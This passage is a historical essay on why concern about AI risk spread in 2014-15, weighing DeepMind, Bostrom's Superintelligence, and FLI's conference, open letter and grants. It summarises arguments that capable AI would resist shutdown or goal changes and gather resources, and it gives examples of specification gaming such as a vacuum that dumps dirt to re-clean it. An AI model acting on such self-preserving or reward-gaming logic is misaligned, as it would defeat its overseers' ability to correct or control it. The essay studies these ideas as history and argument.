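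On this evidence, Hassabis's argument made Musk worry about AI. The sale probably gave him a reason to voice that worry publicly, though this is an inference from the dates. Musk's impression of DeepMind's progress helps explain why he thought the danger was so close by November.

### Why Musk's access cannot explain the first warning

Even a full explanation of Musk's behaviour would not explain how the wave of concern began. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek published their article about two months before Musk spoke on CNBC, and none of them was an investor in DeepMind. Private access could have been the trigger only if someone who had it passed on what they knew.

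Tallinn is the most likely person to have told any of the four about work at DeepMind, since he had helped to found CSER and Hawking was already one of its advisers. But there is no known record of him or Musk doing so, and Russell, at least, had spoken about the danger of AI the year before.

The October headlines, by contrast, were about Musk. Without his remark at MIT, the press would have had far less to write about that autumn, and without DeepMind he might never have taken up the subject. Private access to DeepMind therefore probably increased public attention to AI risk, mainly by putting Musk in touch with a man who already knew the argument about it.

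## Bostrom's Superintelligence as the cause

When Hassabis warned Musk about superintelligent machines in 2012, the argument he used appeared mainly in blog posts, conference papers and conversations with the few people who knew it. In July 2014 Oxford University Press published the argument in *Superintelligence*, a book by Bostrom, an Oxford professor, with more than sixty pages of notes and references. According to this explanation, widespread concern began because scientists and business leaders could now repeat the argument without embarrassment.

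Bostrom told Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile, that academics had avoided AI risk for fear of looking like crackpots, and that the subject had traditionally belonged to "cranks", popular media and science fiction. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, describes earlier writing on the subject as mostly conference papers, edited volumes and books by journalists. He found *Superintelligence* clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than any of it. The book's supporters compare it to *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book on pesticides that helped start the environmental movement.

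The explanation also fits the content of the warnings, which were about human extinction. A program learning to play Breakout is not enough reason to expect that. It also takes an argument that people could lose control of very capable machines, and Bostrom gave the fullest version of that argument.

### How Bostrom wrote the book

Bostrom wrote his first paper on superintelligence in the 1990s. He predicted that people would probably build machines cleverer than themselves even if nobody could guarantee that the machines would be safe. His readers then were mostly transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits through technology. According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom later found subjects such as bioengineering and nanotechnology less compelling, and he pasted the AI chapter of his planned book on existential risks into a new file, which became *Superintelligence*.

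An early Oxford University Press catalogue entry for *Superintelligence* lists thirteen chapters, two fewer than the published book. The fourth is "Singularity Dynamics", which became "The kinetics of an intelligence explosion". Bostrom writes in the book that "singularity" has too many utopian associations to be useful. The early list lacks the published chapters on competing AIs and on strategy. Neither version has a chapter on recent breakthroughs.

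Judging by its references, the manuscript of *Superintelligence* was probably close to finished when DeepMind posted the Atari preprint in December 2013, though Bostrom may have made small changes later. He consulted some of the websites he cites as late as 29 October 2013. At least one reference is to a 2014 article, but he co-wrote it and could have listed it before it came out.

In the book's acknowledgments, Bostrom thanks sixty people for extensive discussions. They include Hassabis and Legg of DeepMind, its investors Musk and Tallinn, and Russell and Tegmark, who co-wrote the Hawking article. He separately thanks eleven people, including Sandberg, Muehlhauser and the book's editor, for especially detailed comments, which suggests that they read drafts. The eleven do not include Russell, Tegmark or any of DeepMind's founders or investors.

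Bostrom could therefore have heard about DeepMind's work privately. But he had been writing about dangerous AI since the 1990s, long before the company existed. The clearest trace of DeepMind's founders in his references is Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, which also predates the company.

In an interview with Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom later described three aims for *Superintelligence*. He wanted to draw attention to the danger, to break the problem of control into pieces that researchers could work on, and to give a more realistic picture of humanity's future. The only audience he had in mind was an earlier version of himself, which he admits in the book's preface "could prove a narrow demographic". He told Fitch that he considered the first aim achieved, but the attention had other possible causes, and Bostrom is not the best judge of his own book's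 influence.

### The argument in four steps

Bostrom gives the argument about AI risk a more exact form, in four steps:

1. Machines could become far more intelligent than people, perhaps soon after they reach the human level.
2. A very intelligent machine could have almost any final goal.
3. Almost any final goal would give the machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources.
4. People must therefore learn to control such a machine before they build it.

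Bostrom supports the first step with a simple formula for how fast a system's intelligence grows:

Rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, the effort comes from human researchers. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, most of it comes from the system itself, so each improvement increases the effort available for the next one.

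An example with invented numbers shows how strongly the speed of growth depends on recalcitrance. Suppose a system's intelligence is 1,000 on some scale, it supplies effort equal to its intelligence, and its recalcitrance stays at 10. It then gains 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 points in intelligence a year, or 10%, and doubles about every seven years. With a recalcitrance of 0.1, it would double in less than a month. But if recalcitrance starts at 10 and rises in proportion to intelligence, the system gains a constant 100 points a year.

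The second step is the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is the ability to achieve goals, so it doesn't determine which goals a machine has. Brundage gives the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein that wants only to count the blades of grass in a yard. Such a person would be very strange, but the idea isn't contradictory, and a machine's designers can combine abilities and goals in ways that evolution did not.

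The third step is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom lists five things that would help with almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. The grass counter can't count if someone switches it off, and it will count less if someone gives it a different goal. It therefore has a reason to prevent both, even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

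The last step follows from the other three. Bostrom writes in the preface that an unfriendly superintelligence would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences, so people would probably get only one chance. Choosing a safe goal is also harder than it sounds. Brundage quotes Stuart Armstrong's example of a machine told to keep people "safe and happy", which might seal them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Much of the book examines possible safeguards, such as confining the machine, limiting its abilities or having it only answer questions. Brundage concludes from this discussion that most approaches that sound appealing would be surprisingly dangerous.

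None of the four steps depends on deep learning. Bostrom considers several routes to superintelligence, including simulating a scanned human brain and genetically enhancing people, although he thinks AI is the most likely. His second and third steps apply to any capable agent with a goal, whether its makers trained a neural network or wrote every rule by hand.

In a 2015 review in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, Ben Goertzel writes that Bostrom treats intelligent systems as reward-maximisers, and so mistakes the dangers of one design for the dangers of AI in general. If Goertzel is right, Bostrom's argument applies best to programs trained by reinforcement learning, such as DeepMind's DQN. But researchers had been building such programs for decades, so the argument still would not depend on DeepMind's work.

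The other main objections, three of which Brundage's review collects, concern the first step. The economist Robin Hanson argues that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so no single project could improve all of them much faster than the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who studied the book closely, found little evidence that more funding reliably speeds up a technology's progress. Yoshua Bengio thinks growing complexity may one day stall AI research, which Bostrom would call a steep rise in recalcitrance. Brundage thinks Bostrom leaves the matter unsettled but shows that the possibility deserves research now.

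### What Bostrom wrote about recent progress in AI

Bostrom wrote in the preface that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough was near. He thought it somewhat likely that superintelligence would arrive this century.

Any influence of deep learning on the book should show in the first chapter, which reviews the history of AI and the state of the art. Bostrom describes neural networks there as one of the techniques that revived the field in the 1990s, and mentions a network that learned to distinguish submarines from mines and sea life by their sonar signals. He says he does not intend to "sing the praises" of neural networks or to rank them above other methods. He cites a 1986 paper on training networks with many layers. The bibliography includes neither the paper on the 2012 ImageNet winner nor the Atari preprint, and the index has no entry for deep learning,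 DeepMind or Atari.

The chapter also has a table of twelve games that computers play well, from checkers to Go, but none of them is a video game. Its example of reinforcement learning is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from 1992.

Bostrom does mention a "resurgence of interest in AI" in the last few years, which he thought might lead to new attempts at AGI. As evidence of this interest, he cites the 160,000 people who signed up for a free online course at Stanford in 2011. The passage is odd because he knew Hassabis and Legg, and DeepMind had already been pursuing AGI for about three years. He may have thought its progress unimportant or felt unable to discuss it. Elsewhere in the book he stresses that AI projects must be able to keep sensitive information secret, so his silence about DeepMind is weak evidence of what he knew.

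His examples of software behaving in unwelcome ways are also old or simple. One is Eurisko, a program that won a national naval war game in 1981 and 1982. It sent out thousands of small, expendable ships and, in the second year, sank its own damaged vessels. Another is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading briefly cut the value of the American stock market by a trillion dollars. Bostrom notes that the trading programs were not especially intelligent. When conditions changed, they kept following instructions that had been sensible in normal conditions.

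The 2016 paperback keeps the same account of neural networks and the same table of games. Newspapers had been writing about DeepMind for two years by then, but Bostrom evidently did not think his argument needed this news.

### Where the argument came from

Little in the argument was new in 2014. Bostrom quotes at length I. J. Good's 1965 description of the intelligence explosion, which is the argument's first step. Good also hinted at the last step when he noted that people would benefit from a superintelligent machine only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

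The third step has a more recent source, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's 2008 conference paper *The Basic AI Drives*. Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to develop the same drives, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Bostrom lists this paper and two others by Omohundro.

Bostrom's largest debt is probably to Yudkowsky. The bibliography lists nine of Yudkowsky's works, from 2001 to 2013. Goertzel, who had followed Yudkowsky's writing since the 1990s, concludes that Yudkowsky had expressed every big idea in *Superintelligence* at some point, often more bluntly. He describes the book as combining Yudkowsky's creative ideas with Bostrom's skill in analysis and communication, but admits that this is somewhat unfair to Bostrom, who contributed many detailed ideas of his own. Khatchadourian likewise writes that Bostrom did not intend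 a work of "deep originality" and that his contribution was to bring philosophical rigour to a messy set of ideas. Yudkowsky seems to value the book for a similar reason. *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence*, a page he wrote with others, calls it the original book-length introduction to the theory of AI alignment, the problem of giving AI suitable goals.

The book could have been a cause even though its ideas were not new. Because the argument was already old in 2014, the explanation for its spread has to be how Bostrom presented it, who he was and who published it.

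An earlier book allows a partial test of this. In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković and that included a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI as a danger to the world. It had the same publisher as *Superintelligence* and made much of the same argument, but no run of public warnings followed. In 2013 the journalist James Barrat published *Our Final Invention*, about AI and "the end of the human era", but the first serious warning of the wave did not come until April 2014.

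Neither comparison is exact, because Yudkowsky's chapter was one of many in a book about all kinds of disaster and Barrat lacked Bostrom's academic standing. Still, a respected publisher was not enough to make AI risk a mainstream concern in 2008, and a whole book on the subject does not seem to have been enough in 2013. Either *Superintelligence* was much more persuasive than its predecessors or readers had become more willing to listen.

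### Whether the ideas spread before the book did

The book went on sale after both the Hawking article and Musk's CNBC interview, so it came too late to be the trigger unless the people involved had learned of its contents earlier.

Bostrom gives some reason to think they had. He writes in the acknowledgments that he let many of the ideas "seep out" while he was working, and that they had become part of a wider conversation. Russell and Tegmark took part in that conversation. Tegmark had known Bostrom since at least 2005, when the two published a short paper in *Nature* on the likelihood of a doomsday catastrophe. In their article with Hawking, Russell and Tegmark also name FHI, Bostrom's institute, among the few places where people were studying the problem.

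But no known record shows that any of the four authors read the manuscript. Its acknowledgments do not mention Hawking or Wilczek, and the article credits the idea of self-improving machines to Good, whom anyone interested in the subject could have read. Hawking had also expressed a similar worry long before. Bostrom's bibliography includes a 2001 newspaper report headlined "Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking".

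Bostrom's talks and papers may well have helped shape the April article, but they cannot explain why it came out that spring, because he had been discussing the subject for more than fifteen years.

Musk's case is similar. Bostrom names him in the acknowledgments, which he must have written before the book went to the printer, so they had talked before July 2014, perhaps well before Musk's CNBC interview in June. By then Hassabis had already alarmed Musk. The book may have given Musk better arguments, and he recommended it on Twitter in August.

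But *Superintelligence* can't have given Musk his sense of urgency. He based his forecast of serious danger within ten years on what he knew of DeepMind. Bostrom wrote that human-level AI had a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, and he himself expected it later than the experts whose forecasts he cited. He argued for acting early because the problem of control might take a very long time to solve.

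### Sales and endorsements

*Superintelligence* sold well for a difficult academic book. It ranked seventeenth on the New York Times list of best-selling science books for August 2014, according to Wikipedia's article on the book, and Khatchadourian calls it a Times best-seller. Musk's tweet about the book came the same month, so the ranking may partly reflect the attention he brought to it. Seventeenth place on a specialised list does not suggest a mass readership, and far more people probably heard about the argument from headlines than read the book.

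The endorsements were more impressive than the ranking. Bill Gates recommended the book the following year, and the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered it important. But Bostrom thanks Singer, Parfit and Musk for discussions, so the book did not introduce them to the subject. Khatchadourian writes that Hawking "echoed" the book's warning, but Hawking's article appeared before the book.

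Specialist reviewers took the argument seriously without accepting all of it. Brundage, who submitted the first version of his review in September 2014, wrote that Bostrom had demolished the view that people could safely ignore the risks of superintelligence. He also found few concrete proposals. For example, Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but gives little guidance on which technologies these are or how to do it. Goertzel agreed that the argument for extinction had some logical basis, but complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky show only that a terrible outcome is possible and then often discuss it as if they had shown it was likely.

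### Whether progress in AI helped the book find readers

Even if *Superintelligence* was written without regard to deep learning, deep learning could still be the reason it found readers. Khatchadourian suggests that the book "struck a nerve" perhaps because AI had recently made striking advances. Bostrom told him that almost nobody had paid attention for "all these long years", during which his argument had changed much less than the technology had.

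Goertzel recalls that when he used to tell people he was trying to build AGI, they said it was impossible. By 2015 they were just as likely to ask, "didn't Google already do that last year?" He thinks this apparent progress in AI led Musk, Hawking and Gates to speak out, although he adds that Bostrom's book may have been part of what worried them. His conversations are first-hand evidence of a change in mood. His explanation of why the three men spoke out is only an opinion, and Musk's own account gives more weight to DeepMind than to progress in general.

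Newspaper debates about the warnings also suggest that much of the public judged Bostrom's argument by the current state of AI, despite what he had written in his preface. Brundage complains that many articles tried to refute Musk and Gates by describing how limited AI still was. He thinks this misses Bostrom's point, since the problem of control could need decades of work even if advanced AI was decades away. News of progress would have made the book more convincing to readers who judged it by the current technology.

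The evidence is therefore strong that Bostrom wrote the book independently of deep-learning news, but the evidence about its readers suggests that such news helped the book. It came too late to start the rise in concern about AI risk, but was well placed to add to it from the summer of 2014 onwards, when Musk's warnings gave people a reason to look for a fuller statement of the argument.

In his last chapter, Bostrom also called for a network of well-informed donors, for the recruitment of people who cared about safety, and for AI researchers to commit themselves publicly to safe development. FLI's conference, its open letter and Musk's gift followed within about seven months of publication. But FLI existed before the book came out, and Tegmark had already been discussing the subject with Bostrom. The similarity between Bostrom's recommendations and these events may therefore come more from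 their shared circle than from anything FLI's founders read in the published book.

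## Organisers, money and famous names as the cause

According to the 2015 Scientific American column *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?*, Gates, Hawking and Musk were all "responding to an initiative" by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had co-founded FLI in 2014. On this explanation, concern spread largely because organisers recruited famous names, brought them together with leading AI researchers, wrote a letter that almost anyone could sign and found a billionaire to pay for research.

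The same few people appear at almost every stage. Tegmark co-wrote the Hawking article, helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, answered questions about the open letter and was president of the institute that distributed Musk's money. Tallinn helped to found CSER and FLI and to pay for the conference. In *Prometheus Wired*, a critical essay in the New Left Review on Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, Impett sees the AI-safety world as mainly physicists who popularise science, plus some wealthy industrialists. He grants that AI researchers take part, but calls it a mistake to think that the movement emerged organically.

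Unlike the other causes, organisation also explains why thousands of researchers signed the same text within a few weeks, and why nearly 300 applicants proposed projects on a subject that few of them had worked on before. Progress in AI could have worried the researchers separately, but it can't explain either response.

### Whether the three men were responding to Tegmark

The claim fits Hawking best. His first warning in this period was an April 2014 article he wrote with Tegmark, which mentions FLI. But a newspaper had reported his fear of intelligent machines in 2001, so Tegmark may have prompted him to speak without being the source of his worry.

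Musk heard the argument about AI risk from Hassabis in 2012, before FLI existed. His remarks on CNBC and at MIT in 2014 were answers to questions, and nobody is known to have arranged them. He responded to Tegmark in January 2015 by attending the conference and giving $10 million, but by then he had been warning the public for half a year.

Gates spoke after the conference, the letter and the gift, so they could have prompted him. But when he explained his concern, he said that he agreed with "Elon Musk and some others", and FLI's list of prominent signatories does not include him. Tegmark (2015) reported in *Gates & Musk discuss AI* that by April Gates had called FLI's research programme "absolutely fantastic", but this does not show that the programme had prompted him to speak.

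Scientific American's claim is therefore partly right about Hawking, wrong about Musk's first warnings and at best indirectly true of Gates.

### How FLI began

FLI had five founders, including Tegmark, his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, Tallinn and Viktoriya Krakovna, a student at Harvard. It held its opening event at MIT on 24 May 2014. The panel included Frank Wilczek, another author of the Hawking article, and discussed topics from personal genetics to autonomous weapons and the singularity, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*. AI was one of several subjects, and FLI continued to work on nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well.

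In the epilogue of *Life 3.0*, according to SuperSummary's study guide, Tegmark describes a visit to the Science Museum in London. The history of technology moved him deeply, and he imagined a future in which machines had replaced people altogether. He resolved to concentrate on FLI and AI safety research.

Tegmark has also traced the conference to a New Year's resolution to stop complaining about things without trying to fix them. Wiblin and Harris (2022), in their introduction to a podcast interview with him, date the resolution to 1 January 2015. That cannot be right, because the conference opened the next day, after at least six months of planning. If he made the resolution a year earlier, which is only a guess, he had decided to act before the sale of DeepMind became public.

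The six months of planning, reported in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), are more useful evidence because they mean that FLI was preparing the conference by early July 2014. *Superintelligence* was just going on sale in Britain then, and the "demon" headlines were more than three months away, so the organisers were not simply taking advantage of a subject that was already in the news.

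### The Puerto Rico conference

The scientific organising committee had eleven members, eight of them AI researchers. All three founders of DeepMind served on it, along with Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Impett's description of physicists and industrialists fits FLI's founders better than it fits this committee.

The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) opened with a morning of overview talks. Four three-hour sessions followed:

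- How to increase the economic benefits of AI while limiting the harm to workers.
- Whether, when and how people might create human-level AI, with Hassabis as one of the speakers.
- "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with talks by Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University.
- How the law should treat autonomous systems, including self-driving cars and weapons.

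Only the third session was mainly about AI risk. The organisers asked participants in the second session to leave questions about machines' goals and ethics for later, so they could discuss how soon human-level AI might arrive without first agreeing on whether it would be dangerous. Each of the two full days had more than two hours on the beach for small groups and free time.

FLI did not invite journalists to the conference or tell them about it in advance. Nobody could repeat a talk or remark without the speaker's permission. FLI said this was meant to encourage candid discussion. Researchers could admit to being worried, or say that the worry was silly, without being quoted in the press. The secrecy makes it unlikely that the meeting was mainly a publicity exercise, although Musk's presence was bound to interest the press afterwards.

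Tegmark wanted to move the discussion "from worrying to working". He hoped people would stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on research they could start at once. He was therefore assuming that many people were already worried. In a LessWrong post from the time, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, the writer expected "another extraordinary year" for AI risk becoming mainstream, and so thought 2014 had been one too.

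Participants disagreed about what the conference had changed. Nate Soares, MIRI's new director, wrote in *An Astounding Year* (2015) that he arrived expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious risk. Instead he found a "rapidly-formed consensus" that many challenges lay ahead. He called the conference the turning point, and said that a year earlier fewer than five people had been working full-time on AI alignment. Soares was writing to MIRI's supporters the day before a fundraiser, so he had reason to sound enthusiastic, but his surprise is believable because he was used to so little agreement.

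Selman came away with a different impression. He told Popular Science that superintelligence was one angle people could worry about, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". Both men signed the letter, so they evidently agreed that the subject deserved research, but they disagreed about how dangerous AI was likely to be.

### What the open letter asked for

FLI announced the letter on 11 January 2015. By 18 January more than 4,000 people had signed it, according to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign against autonomous weapons. Nearly 7,000 had signed by the time the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, printed the text in its magazine. The total eventually passed 11,000.

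The four-paragraph letter calls for more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". Its strongest demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It suggests that AI might help end disease and poverty. It refers to the dangers only as "potential pitfalls" and never mentions extinction, superintelligence or loss of control.

This mildness helps to explain why people who could have agreed on few other statements about the future of AI all signed this one. The list of signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, the best-known researchers in deep learning, as well as DeepMind's founders, the president of the AAAI and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. It also includes Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

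GiveWell was unsure whether the signers meant to support research on losing control of AI or had signed without thinking about it. It saw the first as a reason to take the problem more seriously. It also saw the second as a reason for concern, because the people best placed to examine the danger would be failing to do so. But if both readings lead to the same conclusion, the signatures add little support for it.

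The letter refers readers to a longer document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, present in its published form. The first part covers work for the near future, such as forecasting which jobs machines will take over, deciding who is liable when a self-driving car crashes and protecting privacy. It divides the technical work into four problems:

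- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets its requirements does not also do something unwanted.
- **Security:** stopping outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** letting people correct the system after it has started to operate.

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the second problem. Its owner asks it to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container. It can best follow the instruction by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The machine would pass verification because it meets its requirements, but those should have specified a clean floor. Bostrom's paperclip factory goes wrong in the same way, with far worse results.

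The second part applies the same four headings to much more capable systems. Russell and colleagues cite Bostrom and Omohundro on why such systems might gather resources and resist being switched off. They discuss superintelligence and the intelligence explosion last, quoting a 2009 expert panel that was sceptical of an explosion but still wanted more research.

Their case for long-term work requires only that the chance of building AI with human-like breadth is not negligible, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They add that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Somebody could have made this argument in 2005, because it does not depend on recent results. The case for short-term work, however, depends on AI systems coming into use.

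Some people called the agenda "anti-AI", a description that Russell and colleagues "vigorously contest". The accusation suggests that signing put researchers' reputations at some risk, despite the cautious wording.

### Which advances the letter gave as its reason

The letter says directly why the time had come. Progress in AI research "makes it timely" to work on the benefits to society as well as on capability, and the text lists six areas of "remarkable successes":

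- speech recognition
- image classification
- autonomous vehicles
- machine translation
- legged locomotion
- question-answering systems

The letter is some of the best evidence that progress in AI contributed to the wave of concern, because many researchers endorsed it at the time. The progress they had in mind was broader than deep learning. Deep learning had transformed speech recognition and image classification, and was starting to change machine translation, but walking robots and the question-answering systems of the day relied mostly on other methods. The letter credits shared theory, more data and faster computers, and doesn't mention deep learning by name.

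The list includes no games and no program that learned by trial and error, although DeepMind's founders signed the letter and Hassabis gave feedback on the longer document. If the Atari results had persuaded researchers that the subject was urgent, the list would have been an obvious place to mention them. The omission is not conclusive, however, because the list covers areas of practical use, and arcade games are not one of them.

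The letter also has an economic argument. Once a technology leaves the laboratory, even a small improvement can be worth a lot of money, which attracts more investment and leads to further improvements. The letter doesn't name any company, but this argument describes the companies' hiring race fairly well.

The reason given in the letter, however, does not necessarily show why people signed it. People who write a letter for thousands to sign choose the least controversial reason they can find, and almost no AI researcher would deny that AI was making progress. The text the researchers signed describes research only as progressing "steadily". *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), FLI's announcement, used the stronger phrase "rapid progress", and Cecilia Tilli, who attended the conference, told Slate readers that research was "advancing very quickly".

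### Musk's grant programme

Musk cited the letter as his reason for the gift. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), adding that he agreed with them. He had already worried about AI for more than two years, so the organisers probably influenced the timing and purpose of the gift more than his concern about AI.

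Within weeks, FLI asked for proposals. It received more than 300 applications for nearly $100 million in total. On 1 July it chose 37 projects to share roughly $7 million over up to three years. That comes to more than $2 million a year, compared with the $1.75 million that MIRI and FHI together spent on AI risk in 2014.

The awards varied greatly in size:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| New research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge | $1.5 million |
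| MIRI | $300,000 |
| Study of human control over AI weapons | $136,000 |
| AI Impacts, a small forecasting project | $49,310 |

The other grants averaged around $150,000 each. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists three projects on systems that learn what people want by watching them, one on AI that explains its decisions, and one on the economic effects of AI. MIRI's main project was about keeping superintelligent systems in line with human values. FLI kept back the remaining $4 million of Musk's money for whichever areas proved most promising.

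Musk supplied part of the $7 million, and Open Philanthropy, a project that GiveWell had set up with the foundation Good Ventures, supplied $1,186,000. Musk had limited the first round to $6 million, spread equally over three years, and the reviewers had more good proposals than that amount would cover.

FLI's conference helped bring Open Philanthropy into the field. GiveWell had been trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists paid so little attention to AI risk. When it heard that FLI was planning a meeting on the subject, it put most of its investigation on hold and sent people to the meeting. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015 and promised FLI at least $1 million around May. It might well have reached the same decision without FLI, since it was already investigating, but probably later and with fewer researchers ready to accept its funding.

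Open Philanthropy also criticised the programme for attracting fewer very strong first-round proposals than FLI had led it to expect. FLI advised finalists that requests for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Deep learning received a fairly small share of the first money spent on AI risk, whatever part it had played in causing the concern.

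### The "killer robot" headlines

The press made the letter sound alarming. In the same week, Popular Science attacked CNET and BBC News for headlines that presented it as a warning about a threat to humanity. It complained that neither had interviewed the people who wrote the letter, and that reporters kept recycling quotations from Musk and Hawking, who were not AI researchers. Krakovna told the magazine that the coverage alarmed her. Selman said the letter was meant partly to calm the fears that journalists were spreading.

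Musk's gift led to more headlines about robots. The Christian Science Monitor published *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015), and socalTECH was more sensational with *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015). FLI announced the grants in July, the week a new *Terminator* film opened. Tegmark said the trouble with the film's scenario was not that it would happen but that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

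The criticism is fair about the letter's text, since its four paragraphs don't mention killer robots, but less fair about the concerns behind it. The conference had included three hours on the intelligence explosion, the longer document discussed machines that resist being switched off, and some of the signers thought human extinction a real possibility. Musk soon announced his gift and spoke of scenarios from which human civilisation does not recover, and Popular Science then added an update admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence.

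FLI also welcomed some of the coverage. Galef's announcement lists the BBC, CNET and Popular Science among its samples of press reports, and FLI's end-of-year review counted appearing in the same outlets as an achievement. There is little sign of a professional publicity campaign, though. Volunteers ran FLI, and Open Philanthropy noted that no public-relations specialist had worked on the grants.

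Researchers could sign the letter because its wording was mild. Reporters cared about it because Musk and Hawking had signed it, and they took their descriptions of the danger from what the two men had said in 2014. Without those earlier warnings, a call for research into verification and validity would probably have interested specialists but very few journalists.

### Why the researchers came

Like FLI, CSER had Tallinn's support and famous names, but it still had no research programme seventeen months after its announcement. FLI went from its opening event to a letter signed by the leaders of the field in less than eight months. This suggests that famous names and a rich supporter were not enough to explain FLI's success.

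Skill explains some of the difference between CSER's results and FLI's. CSER applied for an academic grant and waited, whereas FLI held a meeting, gave AI researchers most of the seats on the organising committee and asked them for something they could easily agree to. Open Philanthropy was impressed by how quickly FLI had arranged this. But at least three things had also changed by the time FLI sent its invitations.

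AI had become a large business. Kumar's account of the grants begins with "rapid industry investment" in smarter systems, and Tegmark told Malay Mail (2015) that until then all the investment had gone into making AI more intelligent. Researchers whose work reached millions of customers had more reason to discuss its effects than those whose programs rarely left the laboratory.

DeepMind's founders had worried about AI risk for years, and they now worked at Google. They helped to organise the conference, and Google's chief lawyer sat on one of its panels. In 2011, an invitation from Shane Legg would have come from an unknown start-up. The sale may therefore have helped the organisers, mainly by giving people who already accepted the argument a more important position in the field.

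The warnings of 2014 gave even sceptical researchers a motive to take part. Selman wanted to correct the public's impression of AI, and helping to write the letter was a better way to do that than ignoring it. This motive would have been much weaker in 2012, when few people outside the field had heard that AI might be dangerous.

Tegmark himself said in a 2015 interview with Pogue, *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, that the basic idea of what could go wrong was "very old", but that "suddenly, a lot of people are taking seriously" the possibility of seeing it in their lifetimes. The organisers can take much of the credit for the letter, the grants and the number of researchers involved, but they could not have achieved this so quickly if many of the people they invited had not already been willing to listen.

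## What Hawking, Russell, Gates and Wozniak gave as their reasons

If news from DeepMind set off the concern, we would expect at least some of the people who gave warnings to mention it. Musk did, in his message to Edge. Hawking, Russell, Gates and Wozniak also gave reasons for their concern between February 2014 and June 2015, mostly in a few sentences and often because someone had asked. They did so before AlphaGo and before anyone had written a history of the period.

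### How the Hawking article came about

Hawking and his co-authors wrote their April 2014 article as a comment on the film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who becomes a superhuman machine. The Huffington Post version, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), opens with the film's debut "this weekend", and its title plays on the film's. A blogger who reposted it on 22 April remarked that Hawking rarely co-wrote opinion pieces, especially about blockbusters.

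All four authors were already scientific advisers to Tegmark's new institute, FLI. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark also advised CSER, as Moss (2014) pointed out on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty.

Tegmark had published much of the text before the film came out, in early 2013, when Edge asked its contributors what people should worry about. His answer, in Edge's *Life As We Know It*, already mentions self-driving cars and a computer's win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* It makes the same argument that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a brain does, and credits the idea of an intelligence explosion to the same two people, I. J. Good and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In both texts, future machines outsmart financial markets, out-invent human researchers and out-manipulate human leaders.

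In 2013 Tegmark noted that many experts were sceptical about such machines, and he did not claim they were near. He argued that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a lifetime would justify spending at least 1% of GDP on studying it.

At least one of the four authors therefore had the argument, and much of its wording, almost a year before the Atari preprint and the sale of DeepMind. He cannot have got it from either event, although either could have encouraged him to use it again or made his co-authors more willing to sign.

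The film better explains the article's timing. It made superintelligence topical for a few weeks, which gave editors a reason to print four scientists' views on it. *Transcendence* may even qualify as the trigger of the first serious warning under the strict definition, since the article would probably not have appeared that April without it. But the film cannot have caused a worry that Tegmark had already published. It also cannot have been a response to the Atari preprint, which appeared only four months before it, because studios need far longer than that to make a film.

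### Which achievements the authors named

The article's main argument hardly depends on recent progress. Hawking, Russell and colleagues argue that machines could in principle surpass people and then improve themselves, that this could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that almost nobody is preparing for it. They compare this lack of preparation to receiving a message from aliens who will arrive in a few decades and replying that we'll leave the lights on. They mention autonomous weapons as a near-term danger and job losses as a medium-term one, for which they cite *The Second Machine Age* by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee.

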